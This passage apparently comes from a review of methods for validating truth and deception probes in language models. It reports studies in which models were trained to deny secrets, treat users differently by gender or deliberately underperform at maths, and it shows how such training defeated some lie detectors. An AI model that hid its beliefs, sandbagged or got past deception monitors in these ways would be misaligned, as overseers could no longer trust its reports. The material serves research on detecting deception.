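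Training on replies to questions helped the probes catch misleading statements, and Berger suggests that the probes may have begun to detect deceptiveness. But they could instead have detected replies that don't fit the question, such as a statement about predators in reply to a question about hippopotamuses. Testing the probes on harmless off-topic replies would help check this. With Mistral, the probe flagged misleading statements more often than lies, which can't be explained by the probe detecting falsehood. However, Mistral's probes were only 61% to 66% accurate on ordinary sentences.

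Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a detector of known falsehoods could also catch strategic deception. Berger disputes this, but Smith et al.'s proposal includes follow-up questions. If the examiner had asked Bronston directly about personal accounts, he would have had to admit to them or lie. Follow-up questions make a lie detector more useful against misleading statements, but only if someone thinks of the right question. Berger instead proposes looking for what the model represents the listener as believing, and flagging replies that the model represents as giving the listener a false belief.

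### When the probe and the model disagree

The simplest convergent test compares a probe's output with the model's own answers. When the two disagree, researchers have sometimes concluded that the model knows the right answer but doesn't give it. For example, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a truth probe with 94% accuracy and infers that a model may have determined what is true even when it answers wrongly.

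In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They trained linear probes on the final layer to judge whether an answer was correct, then compared the probes' outputs with the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. They also tried a weighted average of the two. The table gives the accuracy for GPT-J.

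| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

They sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In "confabulation", the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe does better on some questions and the model on others, which would explain why averaging their predictions helped so much on SciQ. They used "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without claiming that the model intended anything. Only CREAK had a substantial number of such cases, and it also had many where the probe was wrong.

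When a model confabulates, a probe can seem to detect more knowledge than it does. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the model answers "yes" with 90% confidence, while the probe gives "no" a probability of 55%. If the probe is well calibrated, "no" is correct for about 55 of the questions. The probe's accuracy is then about 10 points higher than the model's, but only slightly better than chance. In Liu, Casper and colleagues' data, much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration of this kind.

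The comparison was also uneven because the probes learned from many labelled examples and the model received none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its answers were 6.9 points more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. So a gap between a probe and a model's answers is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless both are confident and the model has had similar help with the task. The proportions could differ in current models, and the researchers expected better prompts to change them, especially on CREAK.

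Convergent evidence is stronger when the methods have less in common. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that if a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict many different outputs. It applies this idea to screening for kidney disease, forecasts of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is lying. Researchers could test a probe the same way. The probe's score for "this patient has kidney disease" should predict the model's diagnosis, the tests it recommends, and the odds it would accept.

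### Independence from confounds

The reversed tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance provide discriminant evidence, since each tests a truth probe against one alternative explanation. Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how much of a score's variation comes from the construct. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed their advice to quantify validity.

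The method is easy to apply to the earlier example of a probe that responds to both truth (T) and compliance (C):

score = 0.5T + 1.8C + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1. If T and C are independent in the test data, the total variance is 0.25 + 3.24 + 1 = 4.49. Truth accounts for 6% of this, compliance for 72% and noise for 22%. If T and C always agree, the score is 2.3T plus noise, and truth appears to account for 84%. A single AUROC from ordinary data conceals this difference, whereas test data with all four combinations of truth and compliance would reveal it.

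Even a full set of these estimates covers only the alternatives researchers have named. In von Klinski and colleagues' study, one probe on Gemma 4 passed all three reversed tests but failed on the personas.

### Coherence across related sentences

Probabilities for related sentences constrain each other. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.8 and "Proust was French" 0.7, it should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. Swapping the two parts shouldn't change that probability, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup".

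These tests don't require labels, so researchers can test a probe on the disputed or unknown claims they most want to use it for. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. However, the proofs about contrast-consistent search showed that many properties other than truth are coherent too.

A failed coherence test is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the probe measures the wrong thing or that the model's beliefs are inconsistent, as people's often are. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in models' representations of true, false and indeterminate statements. It recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree, and separates how strongly a model holds a belief from how well the belief survives new information.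 A small violation is therefore not a good reason to reject a probe, unlike a large change in score after a rewording that keeps the meaning.

### Statements the model gets wrong

To find out whether a probe measures truth or belief, researchers need to test it on statements the model is mistaken about. Suppose a model has the right belief about 95 of 100 statements. A perfect truth probe would agree with the facts on all 100 and a perfect belief probe on 95, so their overall accuracy would be similar. They would differ only on the other five statements, where the belief probe would reflect the model's mistaken beliefs.

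Von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. This made their labels more secure but removed the cases that could distinguish truth from default belief. Lu's experiments included such cases, and the correctness probes matched the model's judgement more closely than they matched the facts.

Researchers could also create the errors through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which they train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, in the hope that the model will come to believe it. Smith and colleagues describe a study in which this worked only some of the time and failed more often when the claim was implausible. Anyone using such a model to validate a belief probe must therefore first show by other means that the model has the belief.

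### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein combine several of these kinds of evidence. They propose four standards for treating a pattern of activations as a belief:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the probe's outputs should be consistent across logically related sentences and across rewordings.
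- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across subjects. A direction that reverses from one subject to another doesn't meet this standard.
- Use: the model should use the representation to choose its output, in the way that a belief would guide a choice.

Each requirement is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its successes, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. They compare this to learning a foreign language from its speakers, where we have to start by assuming that people are mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but reasonableness is much harder to test than truth.

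They illustrate use with a model that advises someone going out in the rain, who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence of use. In general, though, the behaviour researchers should predict depends on what the model is trying to do, because better beliefs would help an honest model inform people and a dishonest one deceive them.

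The probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid known confounds is a good one to test against these standards. The table uses their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Standard | Evidence for the probe | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An AUROC of 0.976 with true and false answers under the same persona prompt | The assistant knew every answer, so the probe could be reading truth or default belief |
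| Coherence | The training data included negated statements | A high AUROC doesn't show that probabilities for related sentences fit together |
| Uniformity | Training on cities, translations and chemical symbols transferred to subjects such as astronomy and medicine | Fictional worlds were the hardest for the probe |
| Use | None, because the researchers read the activations without changing them | The model may not use what the probe reads |

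On these four standards, the probe has good evidence of accuracy and uniformity, little of coherence, and none of use. The gap in the evidence for coherence is easy to overlook because a probe can have a perfect AUROC without being coherent. For example, if a probe gave every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.8, its AUROC would be perfect, but its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1.7 instead of 1.

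Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against all four standards. The probes were highly accurate in large models, and steering along their directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

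A probe could meet all four standards and still measure something other than belief, because none of them requires discriminant evidence. For example, a direction that represents whether most written sources agree with a sentence would be accurate on settled facts and coherent for most simple statements, and it could also work across subjects and guide the model's answers. Only sentences on which the model disagrees with most sources would distinguish this direction from one that represents belief.

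### Can researchers label deception?

All of these tests become harder when the target is an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers can't yet show that a strategic deception detector works, because there are no examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception.

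Deceptive behaviour can have simpler causes than an intention to change what someone believes. A stick insect's body fools predators without any decision by the insect. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet only because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the other players will believe. Smith and colleagues want to detect this last kind of deception, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To check, an experimenter could change what the listener appears to believe and see whether the model adapts.

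Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whose president asks whether some classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a scene in which it described its posture and voice and assured him that the documents were safe. MASK would label this dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. They accept that the question may have made the model notice something it would otherwise have ignored.

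A prompt might also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. But after the MASK prompts, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. They ruled out simple obedience because telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who called it a lie would be training or testing a detector with a wrong label.

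Smith and colleagues trace these problems to the way we infer mental states. If we know two of what someone believes, what they want and what they do, we can often work out the third. We know roughly what animals want, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A model that gives a wrong answer under pressure might know the right answer and want to mislead the user, accept the prompt's version of the facts and want to be honest, or know the right answer and want to play its part convincingly. In a purely text-based conversation, there may be no action outside the conversation that could settle which explanation is correct.

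They take a functional view of belief, in which a model has a belief to the extent that assuming it helps us predict what the model does. If two sets of beliefs predict the model's behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which one it has. Borsboom and colleagues' first condition would then fail, because a probe can't measure an attribute that doesn't exist in a definite form. Cronbach and Meehl are more tolerant, since they expect a new construct to be vague until researchers know more of the laws that involve it. The problem is less serious for simple facts. If a model places Riga in Latvia when it answers questions, translates and plans journeys, few other beliefs would predict its behaviour as well.

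Even real instances of strategic deception might not share a pattern of activations. A chess program can often make discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without any internal feature that represents such attacks. It finds each one through a separate search of possible moves. If deception in language models is similar, a probe could miss it even with perfect labels.

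One workaround is to use examples in which the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) contains a stated intention to deceive, which makes the labels much clearer. But a detector that does well on these examples may only be detecting the stated intention, and the test doesn't show whether the detector works on models that deceive without writing down their intention.

### Models trained to hide a verified belief

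Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving tried in 2026 to build test cases with better evidence of belief. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for some of these models, also gave unreliable reports about itself. Without any special training, it answered 17% to 27% of questions with a false confession, such as that it had hidden goals.

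Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each reasoned about a secret in its chain of thought but denied it in its reply. Some treated users differently according to their gender while denying that they knew the user's gender, and one deliberately did badly at maths. To check that a model had learned more than to deny its secret, they gave it new tasks where the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. The gender models behaved as intended on 60% to 78% of these, and the maths model reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. A nomological network requires this kind of evidence, because the same belief has to explain the reasoning, the denial and the behaviour on other tasks.

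They tested four detectors, first on ordinary models prompted to lie and then on the trained models. The scores for the trained models are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Trained models |
|---|---|
| Another model that reads the chain of thought | 0.82 |
| Probe on activations after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.65 |
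| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

On prompted lies, the medians were between 0.81 and 0.85. Across 31 models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The last two detectors in the table also failed when Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the gender behaviour, so training can't be the whole reason for their low scores. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version and much worse on the trained one, so the fine-tuning itself appears to have caused its failure.

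What the fine-tuning changed is less clear. It may have taught the models to answer "Did you lie?" differently without altering how they represent the secret. It may also have shifted all of a probe's scores past the threshold, which would lower balanced accuracy even if lies still ranked above honest replies. Training a new probe on some of these models and testing it on the others could help distinguish these explanations.

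The detector that read the chain of thought had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. They point out that tests of lie detectors are circular more generally, because researchers can prove that a model is lying only by detecting the belief it contradicts. The tests can therefore include only lies that are detectable in some way. They conclude that current detectors may be useful alongside other methods of auditing a model, but can't support confident claims about what it believes.
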